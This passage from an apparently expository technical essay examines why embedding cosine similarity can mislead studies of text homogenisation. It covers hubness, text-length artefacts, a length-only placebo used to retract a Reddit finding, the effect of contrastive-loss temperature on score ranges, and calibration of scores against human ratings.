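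Contrastive training also leads sentence encoders to give more weight to informative words, without an explicit weighting rule. Kurita, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Learning-based Sentence Encoders Implicitly Weight Informative Words*, estimated how much each word contributes to the sentence embedding and compared this with the word's information gain, which measures how much its presence changes which other words to expect in the sentence. "The" has a low information gain and "guitar" a much higher one. For plain BERT with the marker token's vector, information gain explained none of the variance in the contributions, but after SimCSE's contrastive training it explained about 30%. For all-mpnet-base-v2, the figure rose from 0.6% to 21.6%. Since these encoders give less weight to common words, any distortion in those words' vectors probably matters less than it does in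 BERT.

The average vector also depends on whether words are weighted by frequency. Yokoi and colleagues built sentence embeddings from GloVe word vectors, and these embeddings scored 46.2 on the STS Benchmark. Subtracting the plain average of the vocabulary, in which "isotropy" counts as much as "the", lowered the score to 45.2. When they weighted the average by how often people use each word, the score rose to 52.3. The average embedding of actual texts needs no such adjustment, because common words already appear more often in those texts.

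Little of this has been tested directly since 2025. *Rethinking Word Similarity* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2025) replaces the cosine with the probability that a classifier mistakes one word for another. This measure agrees somewhat better with human ratings on three word lists, with Spearman correlations of 0.66, 0.67 and 0.44 against 0.59, 0.54 and 0.39 for the cosine, but the paper again studies words in BERT. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that text encoders agree more about the nearest neighbours of frequent words, so results for rare words depend more on the choice of encoder. No one appears to have repeated the 2022 regressions with whole sentences and current encoders, so the drop of 0.01 per doubling should not be applied as a correction to a model's answers.

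### Why generic texts lie near the average

*Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence on how common words affect the embedding of a whole text. The researchers took text embeddings from Qwen, Llama and Mistral models that had no contrastive training, and multiplied each embedding by the matrix the model uses to score candidates for the next token. The top candidates were mostly frequent tokens that had little to do with the text.

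Wu and colleagues propose that the embeddings cluster around an "average token", the vector that would make the model predict every token in proportion to its overall frequency. They calculated this vector, identified the directions in it that most affect the scores of the 100 most frequent tokens, and removed them from the text embeddings. This raised performance on MTEB, a broad collection of embedding tests, by up to 14.1%. The result supports a link between common words and the shared part of the embeddings, which is the main source of anisotropy, but it doesn't prove that the embeddings are centred on the average token.

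With mean pooling, texts with generic wording can be expected to have embeddings close to the collection's average. Words that occur in nearly every text contribute to nearly every embedding, and therefore to the average, while more specific words move a text away from it. Contrastive training can reduce this effect by discounting common words, but it may also strengthen it. For example, if the training pairs are posts and comments, "Thanks, this helped!" is a correct match for posts on every subject, so training may place its embedding near the middle of theirs.

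A refusal from a chatbot may be just such a text. The following example is illustrative, with invented numbers. Suppose that a model has answered questions about sourdough, pizza dough, income tax and football, and that the shared part of each embedding has a squared length of 0.49, close to BGE's baseline on the Reddit comments. The individual parts of the two dough answers have a cosine of 0.25, and all other individual parts are unrelated. The model answers a fifth question with "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", whose shared part has a squared length of 0.81. The formula for shared parts of unequal size gives these cosines:

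| Pair | Calculation | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Sourdough / income tax | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Sourdough / pizza dough | 0.49 + 0.51 × 0.25 | 0.62 |
| Refusal / any of the four answers | √(0.81 × 0.49) | 0.63 |

The refusal is closer to the sourdough answer than the pizza answer is, and it is the nearest neighbour of all four answers. Adding it raises the mean pairwise cosine, H, from 0.51 to 0.56, although it has nothing in common with the other answers. If the model refuses several times, H rises further because the refusals resemble one another. This further increase reflects real repetition, so it makes sense to count refusals separately before computing H.

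The problem is smaller if the shared parts are small. If their squared lengths are 0.25 for the refusal and 0.09 for the answers, the refusal scores 0.15 against each answer, while the two dough answers score 0.32 against each other. An encoder might also represent refusals as a separate subject, far from everything else. A researcher can check this by comparing a few refusals with unrelated answers.

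### Hubs

Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, define a hub as a point that is among the nearest neighbours of very many other points, and hubness as the tendency of a dataset to contain hubs. For each point x, they count N_k(x), the number of other points that have x among their k nearest neighbours. The average of N_k is always k, so if some points have very high counts, others must have low or zero counts. The usual measure of hubness is the skewness of N_k, which is zero if the counts are spread symmetrically around k. In the refusal example, with k = 1, the refusal has a count of 4.

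Hubs arise because a point near the mean is, on average, closer to all the others, and this advantage matters more in many dimensions. Normally distributed points in 100 dimensions typically lie about 10 from the mean and 14.1 from one another. A point only 8.6 from the mean is typically 13.2 from the others. This difference of 0.9 is about as large as the standard deviation of the distances from a single point, and it is enough to put the point in a great many lists of nearest neighbours. In random data with 100 dimensions, Radovanović and colleagues found a rank correlation of about −0.87 between a point's distance from the mean and the number of these lists it appears in, compared with nearly zero in three dimensions. Real data usually form clusters, with hubs near their centres. Cosine distance produced no hubs for normally distributed points centred on the origin, because they have no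 shared direction for a point to be close to.

Encoders trained to compare texts can have hubs too. Nielsen and Hansen (2023), in *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces*, measured the skewness for four of them with k = 10. It was about 2 on news articles and Yahoo questions, but ranged from 6.6 to 11.5 on posts from old internet newsgroups. The highest value was for all-mpnet-base-v2, despite that encoder's low random-pair baseline. Blank texts probably account for part of the high skewness. The newsgroup collection contains 268 of them, and in the case that Nielsen and Hansen examined, ten had counts above 100 while 252 had a count of zero. Identical texts have identical embeddings, so a search for ten neighbours may return the same ten blanks for every other blank. A set of identical refusals could produce hubs in the same way. Still, reducing hubness made neighbours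 more informative. On the newsgroup posts, a classifier that assigns each text the topic of its neighbours made 7 to 9% fewer errors.

Hubs also appear among the internal vectors of language models. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, compared 50,000 short passages by the final vectors of five models and found hubs close to passages with unrelated meanings. They recommend correcting for hubs in such comparisons, and some neighbour-based scores for matching translations do so. Studies of a model's answers seldom make this correction, even when their conclusions depend on lists of nearest neighbours. For example, *Artificial Hivemind* finds that the 50 most similar answers to a query come from about eight models. A few bland answers from each of several models could fill this list because they all lie near the centre, even if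 the models' more specific answers have little in common.

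## Text length

With several widely used encoders, making texts longer moves their embeddings towards the average embedding, as generic wording can. The mean pairwise cosine, H, then rises even if the texts have no more in common than before. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) cites evidence that instruction tuning and training on human preferences systematically lengthen a model's answers, so comparing a model's answers before and after such training partly means comparing short texts with long ones.

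### Why longer texts can look more alike

Mean pooling alone can produce the effect. Token vectors of length 1 can be split into a shared and an individual part just as embeddings can, with a as the squared length of the part that all tokens share. If the individual parts are unrelated, averaging n tokens shrinks their squared length from 1 − a to (1 − a)/n and leaves the shared part as it was. The cosine between two such texts is then about

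a / (a + (1 − a)/n).

With a = 0.3, this gives 0.81 for texts of 10 tokens and 0.98 for texts of 150. In real texts, the tokens also share a subject, which doesn't cancel. If the subject accounts for 0.1 of each token's squared length and the individual part for the remaining 0.6, the cosines are as follows.

| Tokens per text | Different subjects | Same subject |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
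| 40 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| 150 | 0.74 | 0.99 |

At any one length, the cosine separates the two kinds of pair, and the gap between them widens slightly as the texts get longer. But the rise from 0.87 to 0.99 across lengths is not evidence that the texts agree more.

A second explanation concerns the layers before pooling. *Length-Induced Embedding Collapse in Transformer-based Models* (2024) reports that the embeddings of longer texts crowd into a narrow region, and attributes this to self-attention acting as a low-pass filter, which removes fast variation and keeps slow variation. In self-attention, each token receives a weighted average of information from all tokens. This averaging shrinks the differences between tokens, and it shrinks them more in longer texts because the weights are more even. Suppose one relevant word gets e³, or about 20, times the weight of any other word. Among 10 other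 words it receives two thirds of the attention, but among 200 it receives only 9%. The smoothing repeats in every layer, although each layer also adds the token's previous vector back in, which works against it.

Smoothing makes the tokens within a text more alike, but it makes different texts more alike only if they share what remains after smoothing, such as the contribution of frequent words.

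Xiao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Length is a Curse and a Blessing for Document-level Semantics*, separated length from content by repeating texts. They gave MiniLM, a small BERT-like network, contrastive training on pairs of questions averaging 14 tokens. "What is NLP?" and "what is computer vision?" had a cosine of 0.06, which rose to 0.42 when each question was repeated 100 times. Repetition must have changed the token vectors, because otherwise their average would have stayed the same. Xiao and colleagues point to the marker token at the start, which appears only once however often the question repeats. If the marker originally received 20% of the attention and an important word 40%, then after many repetitions the marker's share is close to zero and the copies of the important word together receive 50%, so all tokens move towards the most influential words.

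In MiniLM without the contrastive training, repetition lowered the cosines instead. Xiao and colleagues conclude that contrastive training spreads embeddings evenly only at the lengths that occur in the training data. The experiment shows that length can change a cosine when the meaning stays the same, although chatbots don't repeat a question 100 times in practice.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, a paper by yet another Gao, put most of the blame on the mixing of subjects within a text. If an embedding is the average of k sentence embeddings of length 1, its average cosine with those sentences is

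√(1 − C(k − 1)/k),

where C is the average cosine distance between the sentences. For ten closely related sentences with C = 0.2, this is 0.91. For ten scattered ones with C = 0.8, it is 0.53, so the embedding represents none of them well. Real encoders process the whole text at once and don't average separate sentences, but the relationship held up across five encoders and five collections, with rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.99 between the variety of the sentences and their distance from the text's embedding.

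Gao and colleagues lengthened sentences from scientific abstracts by repeating each sentence, adding the sentences that followed it, or adding random sentences from the collection. When texts grew from one sentence to ten, random additions reduced the average distance between BGE-large embeddings about three times as much as repetition did, and consecutive sentences fell in between. The averaging formula predicts this order. Single sentences from these abstracts have an average cosine of about 0.5. If a text's embedding were just the average of its sentences' embeddings, combining ten random sentences would raise the average cosine to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05), or 0.91, while repetition would leave it at 0.5.

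The same paper proves that mixing always brings embeddings closer together, but for dot products its formula gives a reduction of less than 1/n in a collection of n texts with a positive average cosine. This is negligible for thousands of texts. The large effect comes from dividing by vector length to compute the cosine, because an average of unlike vectors is short.

Mixing also appeared to disrupt nearest-neighbour searches much more than repetition did. When Gao and colleagues searched for the closest match to a sentence, repetition almost never changed the result, but when each text contained ten consecutive sentences, BGE-large returned the expected text only 42% of the time. This figure probably overstates the disruption, because ten overlapping texts contain the sentence and the test counts nine of them as wrong.

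Longer answers usually cover more points, so for someone studying a model's answers, it is hard to tell whether the effect comes from length or from mixing several points, and the distinction may not matter much. The mixing explanation does suggest that an answer listing ten considerations will be affected more than an equally long one that develops a single argument.

### Truncation and position

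Encoders accept a limited number of tokens, and text beyond the limit is usually cut off. Liu and Shu, for instance, processed at most 256 tokens of each Reddit comment with DeBERTa. Chatbot answers can be far longer, averaging 872 words across 13 models on a set of user requests called WildBench in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026). An encoder with a 256-token limit would ignore more than three quarters of an answer of that length. Two answers that open the same way could then get a cosine near 1 even if they go on to recommend different things. Truncation also limits the effect of length, because the encoder receives the same number of tokens from any two texts that exceed its limit.

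Even when a text fits within the encoder's length limit, its beginning tends to affect the embedding more than the rest. In *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024) inserted meaningless placeholder text into documents and compared the embeddings before and after. For encoders that assign a learned vector to each position, an insertion a fifth as long as the document lowered the cosine to 0.885 at the beginning but only to 0.963 at the end. For encoders with another design, ALiBi, the figures were 0.981 and 0.999. The first sentences still had more influence after the researchers shuffled the sentences, so the pattern does not simply reflect people's habit of putting important things first. For individual sentences, however, the correlation between position and influence was weak, at only −0.08 to −0.13. Lee and colleagues suspect that encoders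 learn this bias because developers cut off the ends of long training texts, but they did not test this.

Schuhmacher, Michail and colleagues (2026), in *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings*, joined three to six Wikipedia articles into one document and varied their order. With both encoders they tested, the document's embedding was closest to whichever article came first. One of them, jina-v3, uses mean pooling, which weights all token vectors equally. The bias still occurs because the layers before pooling change the vectors of later articles more than those of the first.

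*PosIR* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten encoders on searches in documents of up to 2,048 tokens. Most favoured the beginning of the document, but NV-Embed-v2 favoured the end. The bias grew with document length. If a chatbot starts every answer by restating the question, most of these encoders will probably rate its answers as more similar than their full content justifies.

### How shrinking comments became a trend

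Liu and Shu's study of Reddit began as a correction to an earlier paper by Liu, which analysed comments from r/AskConservatives and r/AskALiberal between 2019 and 2025. The earlier paper reported that conservatives' comments became more alike after ChatGPT's release at the end of 2022. Liu has since withdrawn that claim, in *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact* (2026). The claim was based on H, measured with DeBERTa, which had been falling among users who label themselves as right-wing in r/AskConservatives. After December 2022, it was 0.0081 above that trend, while left-wing users in r/AskALiberal showed a much smaller change.

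To isolate the effect of length, Liu and Shu took 20,000 comments of at least 150 words and cut each one to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words. From the shortest versions to the longest, H rose from 0.904 to 0.968 with DeBERTa and from 0.452 to 0.612 with BGE. With mpnet, it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 with no steady trend. DeBERTa's increase of 0.064 is eight times the reported break. BGE's increase is even larger, so contrastive training does not always prevent this effect.

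Content varies along with length in this experiment, though Liu and Shu describe length as the only thing that varies. The first 10 words of a comment contain less of its argument than the first 150. But comments that people had written at different lengths showed the same pattern. Random pairs had an average similarity of 0.879 with DeBERTa if both comments had fewer than 15 words, and 0.970 if both had more than 120.

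The average right-wing comment in r/AskConservatives shrank from 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, and then stopped shrinking. With DeBERTa, shorter comments have lower cosines, so H fell and then levelled off. The original analysis fitted a straight line to the years before December 2022 and extended it. The line kept falling but H didn't, so H ended up above it, and this gap looked like a sudden convergence.

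### The length-only placebo

Liu and Shu estimated how much of the effect length could account for by building an artificial version of the data that keeps only the lengths. The procedure has five steps:

1. Sort the sampled comments from all groups and months into narrow bins by word count, with each bin's upper limit about 1.4 times its lower limit.
2. For each group and month, replace every comment with a random comment from the same bin, whoever wrote it and whenever they did.
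3. Compute H for each of these artificial months, using the embeddings already on file.
4. Run the original statistical analysis on the result.
5. Repeat the replacement 50 times and compare the average estimate with the real one.

An artificial month has as many short and long comments as the real month, but no connection to that month's news or to the group's politics. If the effect still appears, comment lengths alone can produce it.

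In Liu and Shu's sample, the change among conservatives was 0.0089 larger than the change among liberals. The placebo produced an average difference of 0.0072, which is 81% as large. For conservatives, the placebo's monthly values correlated with the real ones at 0.97.

Short comments may also differ from long ones in content, for example by containing more jokes or one-line rebuttals, and the placebo would then count the effect of that content as an effect of length. Liu and Shu therefore ran a simulation that held content fixed. For every group and month, they drew 1,000 comments from the same pool of 8,000, all at least 200 words long, and cut them to lengths drawn from that group and month. With DeBERTa, the simulated difference was 0.0069, or 78% of the real one. The simulation reproduced 96% of the real difference for BGE and slightly more than 100% for mpnet. The real difference for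 mpnet was only 0.0031, so length can explain the small effect found even with an encoder that is nearly insensitive to it.

The simulation also showed that the significance test produced too many false positives. At the 5% level, about 5% of results should be significant when there is no effect, but 10 to 15% were significant in simulated data with no change in length. The test corrects for correlation between nearby months, but with only 84 months of data the correction was too small. When one group's comments shrank by 30% over the first two years and then stayed the same length, the test showed a significant change in December 2022 in 55% of runs with DeBERTa and 70% with BGE, although nothing changed that month. Liu's original analysis had given similar results with several statistical designs, but they all used the same H values, so their agreement could not reveal a fault in the measure.

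### Comparing within length bands

As a remedy, Liu and Shu recommend comparing texts only with others of similar length. They divided the comments into five bands at 15, 28, 47 and 86 words, computed H within each band, and averaged the five results with equal weight.

A simplified example with two bands and invented numbers shows why this works. Suppose the average cosine is always 0.88 between two short comments, 0.97 between two long ones and 0.92 between a short and a long one. If half the comments are long, H over all pairs is 0.92. If the share of long comments falls to a fifth, H falls to 0.90, and the forum appears to have become more varied. The average of the two within-band values, 0.88 and 0.97, is 0.925 in both cases.

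The difference between conservatives and liberals in the Reddit data changed as follows. The estimates are in standard deviations of the monthly values in 2021 and 2022, so they can be compared across encoders.

| Encoder | All comments together | Within length bands |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 3.96 (p = 0.02) | 1.09 (p = 0.26) |
| BGE | 2.63 (not significant) | 0.44 (p = 0.72) |
| mpnet | 0.67 (not significant) | 0.08 (p = 0.95) |

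Only DeBERTa had originally shown a significant effect. Its remaining estimate of 1.09 is too imprecise to prove that the true difference is zero, but mpnet's estimate from all six million comments was 0.00. The original effect also fell from 3.26 to 1.03 standard deviations, and was no longer significant, when Liu and Shu fitted the earlier trend only to 2021 and 2022, after most of the shrinking.

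A correction for length can also remove an effect by making the measure insensitive to any change, but comparisons within length bands still detected a different change. In r/AskConservatives, the squared distance between the average embeddings of left-wing and right-wing comments fell from 0.0145 in 2019 to 0.0018 in 2022, whereas a placebo that kept each side's lengths gave less than 0.001 throughout. The two sides apparently did become more alike, but this happened before ChatGPT was released.

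These bands would be of little use for most chatbot answers, nearly all of which would fall into the band above 86 words, so the limits have to come from the texts under study. Bands also remove any real uniformity in length from the comparison. If a model answers every request with about 300 words, readers may reasonably find that repetitive, and a researcher would have to report it separately.

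### Growing answers on Stack Exchange

Liu and Shu repeated the analysis on 575,000 answers from eight Stack Exchange sites, written between January 2018 and March 2024. On two large technical sites, Super User and Unix & Linux, H with DeBERTa rose by about 1.6 standard deviations after November 2022, but the placebo rose by 1.9 and 2.1 standard deviations. Answers had grown longer, from 103 to 109 words on Super User and from 95 to 110 on Unix & Linux. After the correction for length, no encoder showed that the technical sites had become more homogeneous. Without the placebo and the correction, a researcher could easily have reported the rise in H as homogenisation by ChatGPT.

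The replication makes it unlikely that the Reddit result was a coincidence, but it also shows that a correction from one study will not carry over to another. On Stack Exchange, H rose with length under DeBERTa, as before. Under mpnet, it fell until the answers reached about 40 words. Under BGE, which had been very sensitive to length on Reddit, it barely changed. The size and direction of the bias therefore depend on both the encoder and the texts. Liu and Shu have tested only two platforms, both with text written by people, most of it much shorter than a typical chatbot answer.

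### A shared agenda or a shared voice

Texts of equal length can still become more similar because they are about the same event. Liu and Shu call this a shared agenda, as opposed to a shared voice, where people discuss things in the same way. They tried to separate the two by finding the main direction in which each week's embeddings varied and measuring how much of the comments' similarity lay along it. This agenda term explained 78% of the weekly variation in similarity in r/AskALiberal and 44% in r/AskConservatives.

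Liu and Shu also selected 30 political events in advance, such as the first impeachment inquiry into Donald Trump. Similarity between comments in different threads rose in the week of an event and the week after, and the increase had disappeared by the sixth week. None of 500 random selections of other weeks produced a rise as large. There was no rise once they removed the main direction. One direction is a crude proxy for the news, since it could also pick up differences in style, and Liu and Shu present the analysis only as a demonstration of the problem. The rise around these events is still good evidence that H responds to what people talk about. Topics would affect H in the same way if researchers gave a newer language model a narrower set of prompts than an older one.

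### Studies of language models' answers

Liu and Shu examined 31 studies that use embeddings to measure homogenisation or diversity, and rated each one's exposure to length effects based on its encoder and design. The table shows how many they rated as at least medium risk.

| Encoder | Comparison at one time | Comparison over time |
|---|---|---|
| Language model not trained to compare texts | 3 of 4 | 1 of 1 |
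| Sentence encoder | 0 of 9 | 3 of 5 |
| Commercial embedding service | 0 of 5 | 2 of 4 |
| Other or unclear | 1 of 1 | 0 of 2 |

A medium or high rating means that the conditions for a length artefact are present, but the result may still be correct. The ratings are Liu and Shu's own judgements, and four of them rest on incomplete information. Still, Liu and Shu could not confirm that any of the twelve studies that made comparisons over time had adjusted its similarity scores for length. Patel and colleagues' comparison of models from different years is one of the studies at risk of this artefact.

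Some studies of language models check whether text length explains similarity, but often the checks don't settle the question. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) compares scientific hypotheses from 12 models. Models that wrote longer hypotheses also wrote hypotheses that were more similar to each other, with correlations of 0.74 and 0.68 on two collections of papers. The correlation between a model's average length and its similarity to other models was only 0.32 and 0.27, so the paper concludes that length does not explain why different models resemble one another. With 12 models, however, a correlation of 0.32 is compatible with values from about −0.3 to 0.75. In a second task, the correlations between length and similarity to other models were 0.60 and 0.73.

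*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* compares 15 tasks and finds no systematic relationship between length and diversity. For example, answers to the school mathematics problems of GSM8K and to the trick questions of TruthfulQA both average about 140 words, but their diversity scores are 0.128 and 0.262. This is good evidence that length isn't the main influence on diversity across tasks. Length could still affect diversity within a task, but that effect is harder to see when comparing tasks that also differ in other ways. Correct solutions to a mathematics problem, for instance, resemble each other for reasons unrelated to length.

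Schaeffer and colleagues found that all five rewordings of a prompt they tested made models' answers more diverse. Asking the model to answer as a poet increased the average distance between answers the most, by about 30% across all models, and also made the answers 26% shorter. They take this as evidence against an effect of length. But if their encoder gives shorter texts lower cosines, as DeBERTa does, the shorter answers would have inflated the increase. Another rewording supports their conclusion better, because it made answers three times as long and still increased diversity.

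The placebo needs no new embeddings, so it could help in all these cases, but only if the groups' lengths overlap. If one model writes 900-word answers and all the others stop at 300, every replacement for a 900-word answer comes from the same model. The placebo will then reproduce that model's real repetitiveness, which will look like an effect of length.

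## Why the same score means different things for different encoders

Encoders differ in the range of their scores as well as their sensitivity to text length. In *Embeddings and Cosine Similarity*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the user karmiq used two multilingual encoders to compare the word "cat" with three other words.

| Pair | multilingual-e5-base | paraphrase-multilingual-MiniLM |
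|---|---|---|
| cat / mouse | 0.897 | 0.313 |
| cat / house | 0.883 | 0.264 |
| cat / clock | 0.872 | 0.039 |

Both encoders rank the pairs in the same order, but the first encoder's lowest score is almost three times the second's highest. Unrelated or meaningless text can also score high. In *cosine similarity very high for any pair of sentences*, another user, GiliGold, reported that an E5 encoder gave 0.82 for "ajkshdk" and "here", and 0.75 for a sentence about company profits and one about painting. In *Cosine Similarity is always HIGH*, a user of GTE-large got 0.79 for an English sentence and a string of random letters.

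### What the temperature does

E5's developers attribute its high scores to the temperature τ in the contrastive loss, which is also called InfoNCE. If all N wrong candidates have the same cosine, the formula for this loss simplifies to

loss = log(1 + N exp(−gap/τ)),

where the gap is the lead of the text's correct partner over them. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Text Embeddings by Weakly-Supervised Contrastive Pre-training*, the paper that introduced E5, used a temperature of 0.01 and batches of 32,768 pairs, so N is 32,767. According to one of E5's developers, who replied to karmiq, the sentence-transformers encoders use 0.05 by default. The table shows the loss at both temperatures.

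| Partner | Wrong candidates | Loss at τ = 0.01 | Loss at τ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 8.4 |
| 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.00007 | 6.4 |
| 0.90 | −0.10 | practically 0 | 0.00007 |

At a temperature of 0.01, a lead of 0.2 makes the loss negligible. The encoder can pick the right partner out of 32,768 candidates while all its cosines lie between 0.7 and 0.9. At a temperature of 0.05, the same cosines give a large loss, and the lead has to be five times as wide to make the loss equally small.

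*Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss* (Wang and Liu, 2020) derives the gradient that training follows. When the partner leads by 0.2, the gradient that raises its cosine is about 3,000 times weaker at a temperature of 0.01 than at 0.05, so training barely widens the gap further. A low temperature also concentrates training on the closest wrong candidates. At 0.01, the gradient on a wrong candidate with a cosine of 0.85 is about 22,000 times as strong as on one with a cosine of 0.75, but at 0.05 it is only about seven times as strong. This may be why E5's developers found in preliminary experiments that a lower temperature improved ranking.

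The model page *E5-large* on Hugging Face calls scores between 0.7 and 1.0 "known and expected behavior" at this temperature and advises users to rely on the order of the scores. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) gives the same explanation for its BGE encoders in *bge base en v1.5*. It puts their scores at about 0.6 to 1 and warns that a score above 0.5 does not mean that two sentences are similar.

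### Is temperature the whole explanation?

The calculation shows that a narrow band does no harm to the loss at a low temperature, but not why the band is so high. A partner at 0.2 and wrong candidates at 0 would produce the same loss as a partner at 0.9 and wrong candidates at 0.7. The band may be high because E5-base starts from BERT, whose embeddings of random sentences already have an average cosine of about 0.55. The training signal fades once the gaps are wide enough, so it may never pull those embeddings apart.

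A low temperature might also actively narrow the band. In *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026) consider an encoder that cannot rank every partner first. If a wrong candidate's cosine is 0.05 higher than the true partner's and the temperature is 0.01, the loss is about 0.05/0.01 = 5. Halving all the gaps between cosines reduces the loss to about 2.5 without changing any rank. In their experiment on images of handwritten digits, a temperature of 0.01 produced a narrow range of cosines, with matching pairs well below 1 and non-matching pairs well above 0. But they trained two encoders, one for each version of an image, and these can drift apart in a way that E5's single encoder cannot.

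Experiments with a single encoder show the opposite or no clear trend. Wang and Liu trained image encoders and found that lower temperatures spread the embeddings more evenly. In *Effective Post-Training Embedding Compression via Temperature Control in Contrastive Training*, Dinu, Barrett and colleagues (2025) trained text encoders at temperatures from 0.04 to 0.4 and found no consistent relationship between temperature and average cosine. As the temperature rose, search got worse, with the score falling from 46.7 at 0.04 to 38.6 at 0.3, but the grouping of texts by topic improved. They could not train strong models below 0.04, so their results don't cover E5's setting. The E5 developers' explanation is plausible, but confirming it would require comparing text encoders that differ only in whether their temperature is 0.01 or 0.05.

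For a reader of a published score, the range of an encoder's scores matters more than its cause, and that range can change from one version to the next. BAAI released version 1.5 of its encoders partly to make the distribution of scores more reasonable. In the OpenAI forum thread *Why cosine_similarity between embedding vectors is always above .68*, users report that OpenAI's older encoder ada-002 rarely gives scores below .68, whereas its newer encoders give scores as low as about 0.

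### What people think of pairs that score 0.8

Tacheny compared cosine scores from six widely used encoders with the human ratings of the STS Benchmark, which he divided by five to run from 0 to 1. The test set has 1,379 pairs, and people rated 24.5% of them at 0.8 or higher. In the table, precision is the percentage of pairs with a cosine of at least 0.8 that people rated at 0.8 or higher.

| Encoder | Spearman correlation | Pairs with a cosine of at least 0.8 | Precision |
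|---|---|---|---|
| paraphrase-mpnet | 0.861 | 26.1% | 67.2% |
| all-MiniLM | 0.819 | 26.9% | 63.9% |
| all-mpnet | 0.813 | 17.5% | 73.4% |
| bge-base | 0.859 | 41.8% | 52.3% |
| e5-base | 0.864 | 82.6% | 29.6% |
| gte-base | 0.854 | 84.5% | 29.0% |

The encoders rank pairs about equally well, but a threshold of 0.8 is strict for all-mpnet and nearly meaningless for e5-base and gte-base. At that threshold, the precision of e5-base and gte-base is barely above the 24.5% that accepting every pair in the test set would give.

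Human ratings for pairs with a cosine near 0.8 averaged 0.699 to 0.763 with the first three encoders and 0.633 with bge-base, but only 0.189 to 0.209 with e5-base and gte-base. On the original scale, 0.763 is 3.8 out of 5, close to the rating of 4 for the two sentences about boys playing video games. A rating of 0.189 is 0.9 out of 5, about the same as the rating for the sentences about the woman playing the violin and the young lady enjoying the guitar.

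Tacheny's encoders are a few years old, but newer ones differ in the same way. In *G-IdiomAlign*, Ye, Sun and colleagues (2026) paired idioms from nine languages by comparing their English definitions. They scored the same 18,785 pairs of definitions with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and with Qwen3-Embedding-8B. The average scores were 0.67 and 0.78, and 15% of the pairs met a threshold of 0.815 with the first encoder, compared with 37% with the second. Subtracting the average difference of 0.11 from Qwen's scores would not make the two sets of scores match, because the difference was below 0.01 for a tenth of the pairs and above 0.21 for another tenth.

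### Calibrating the scores

Some users rescale the scores to cover a wider range. karmiq mapped the lowest score to 0 and the highest to 1, so "cat" and "clock" got a similarity of 0 only because "clock" was the worst match on the list. One of E5's developers suggested that GiliGold's readers use a fixed formula that maps 0.7 to −1 and 1.0 to 1. This formula doesn't depend on the list, but the new scores are no more meaningful than the old ones.

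Tacheny's calibration ties the scores to human judgement instead. He computes an encoder's cosine s for each of the 5,749 training pairs of the STS Benchmark, then fits a function g that minimizes the squared differences between g(s) and the human ratings. The function must be monotone, so a higher cosine never gets a lower calibrated score. He fits a separate function for each encoder and leaves the embeddings unchanged. He tried three types of function.

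The sigmoid is an S-shaped curve with two constants, p and q:

g(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ps + q))).

The constant p determines how steep the curve is, and g(s) is 0.5 where s = −q/p. As an invented example, fitting might give p = 15 and q = −13.5 for an encoder with a narrow band, and p = 5 and q = −3 for one with a wide band. A cosine of 0.8 then becomes 0.18 for the first encoder and 0.73 for the second. The first encoder would need a cosine of 0.967 to reach 0.73. A weakness of the sigmoid is that even two identical texts, with a cosine of 1, would score only 0.82 with the first encoder and 0.88 with the second. In Tacheny's test, no pair reached 0.9 after calibration with the sigmoid, although people gave many pairs the highest rating.

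Beta calibration adds a third constant, r. It first converts the cosine to u = (s + 1)/2, which lies between 0 and 1, and then uses

g(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r + p ln u − q ln(1 − u)))),

with p and q positive and fitted anew. As the cosine approaches 1, −q ln(1 − u) grows without limit, so the calibrated score can come as close to 1 as the ratings require. The curve can also have a different steepness at each end.

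Isotonic regression assumes no formula. It sorts the pairs by cosine and, wherever the human ratings fall instead of rising, replaces the neighbouring ratings with their average until no fall remains. The resulting curve looks like a staircase. For example, the imaginary encoder Q from the explanation of Spearman correlation gave four pairs cosines of 0.93, 0.94, 0.95 and 0.96, while people rated them 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1. These ratings already rise, so isotonic regression maps each cosine to its pair's human rating, which completely repairs Q's scale.

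To measure the result, Tacheny sorted the test pairs into ten bins by score and averaged the distance between score and human rating across the bins, weighting each bin by its number of pairs. The ranges in the table cover the three types of function.

| Encoder | Calibration error before | Calibration error after | Precision at 0.8 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| paraphrase-mpnet | 0.087 | 0.014–0.018 | 78.9–83.2% |
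| all-MiniLM | 0.084 | 0.024–0.026 | 84.9–85.0% |
| all-mpnet | 0.042 | 0.038–0.039 | 78.9–80.6% |
| bge-base | 0.220 | 0.022–0.025 | 83.1–84.9% |
| e5-base | 0.354 | 0.013–0.017 | 83.1–85.9% |
| gte-base | 0.359 | 0.021–0.022 | 78.9–82.8% |

Calibration raised precision at a threshold of 0.8 from between 29.0% and 73.4%, depending on the encoder, to between 78.9% and 85.9%. The choice of calibration function made little difference except among the most similar pairs. A low calibration error alone is weak evidence, since an encoder that gave every pair the average human rating would also have an error near zero. The improvement in precision is more convincing because it requires the encoder to distinguish similar pairs from dissimilar ones.

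### Why calibration cannot repair a wrong order

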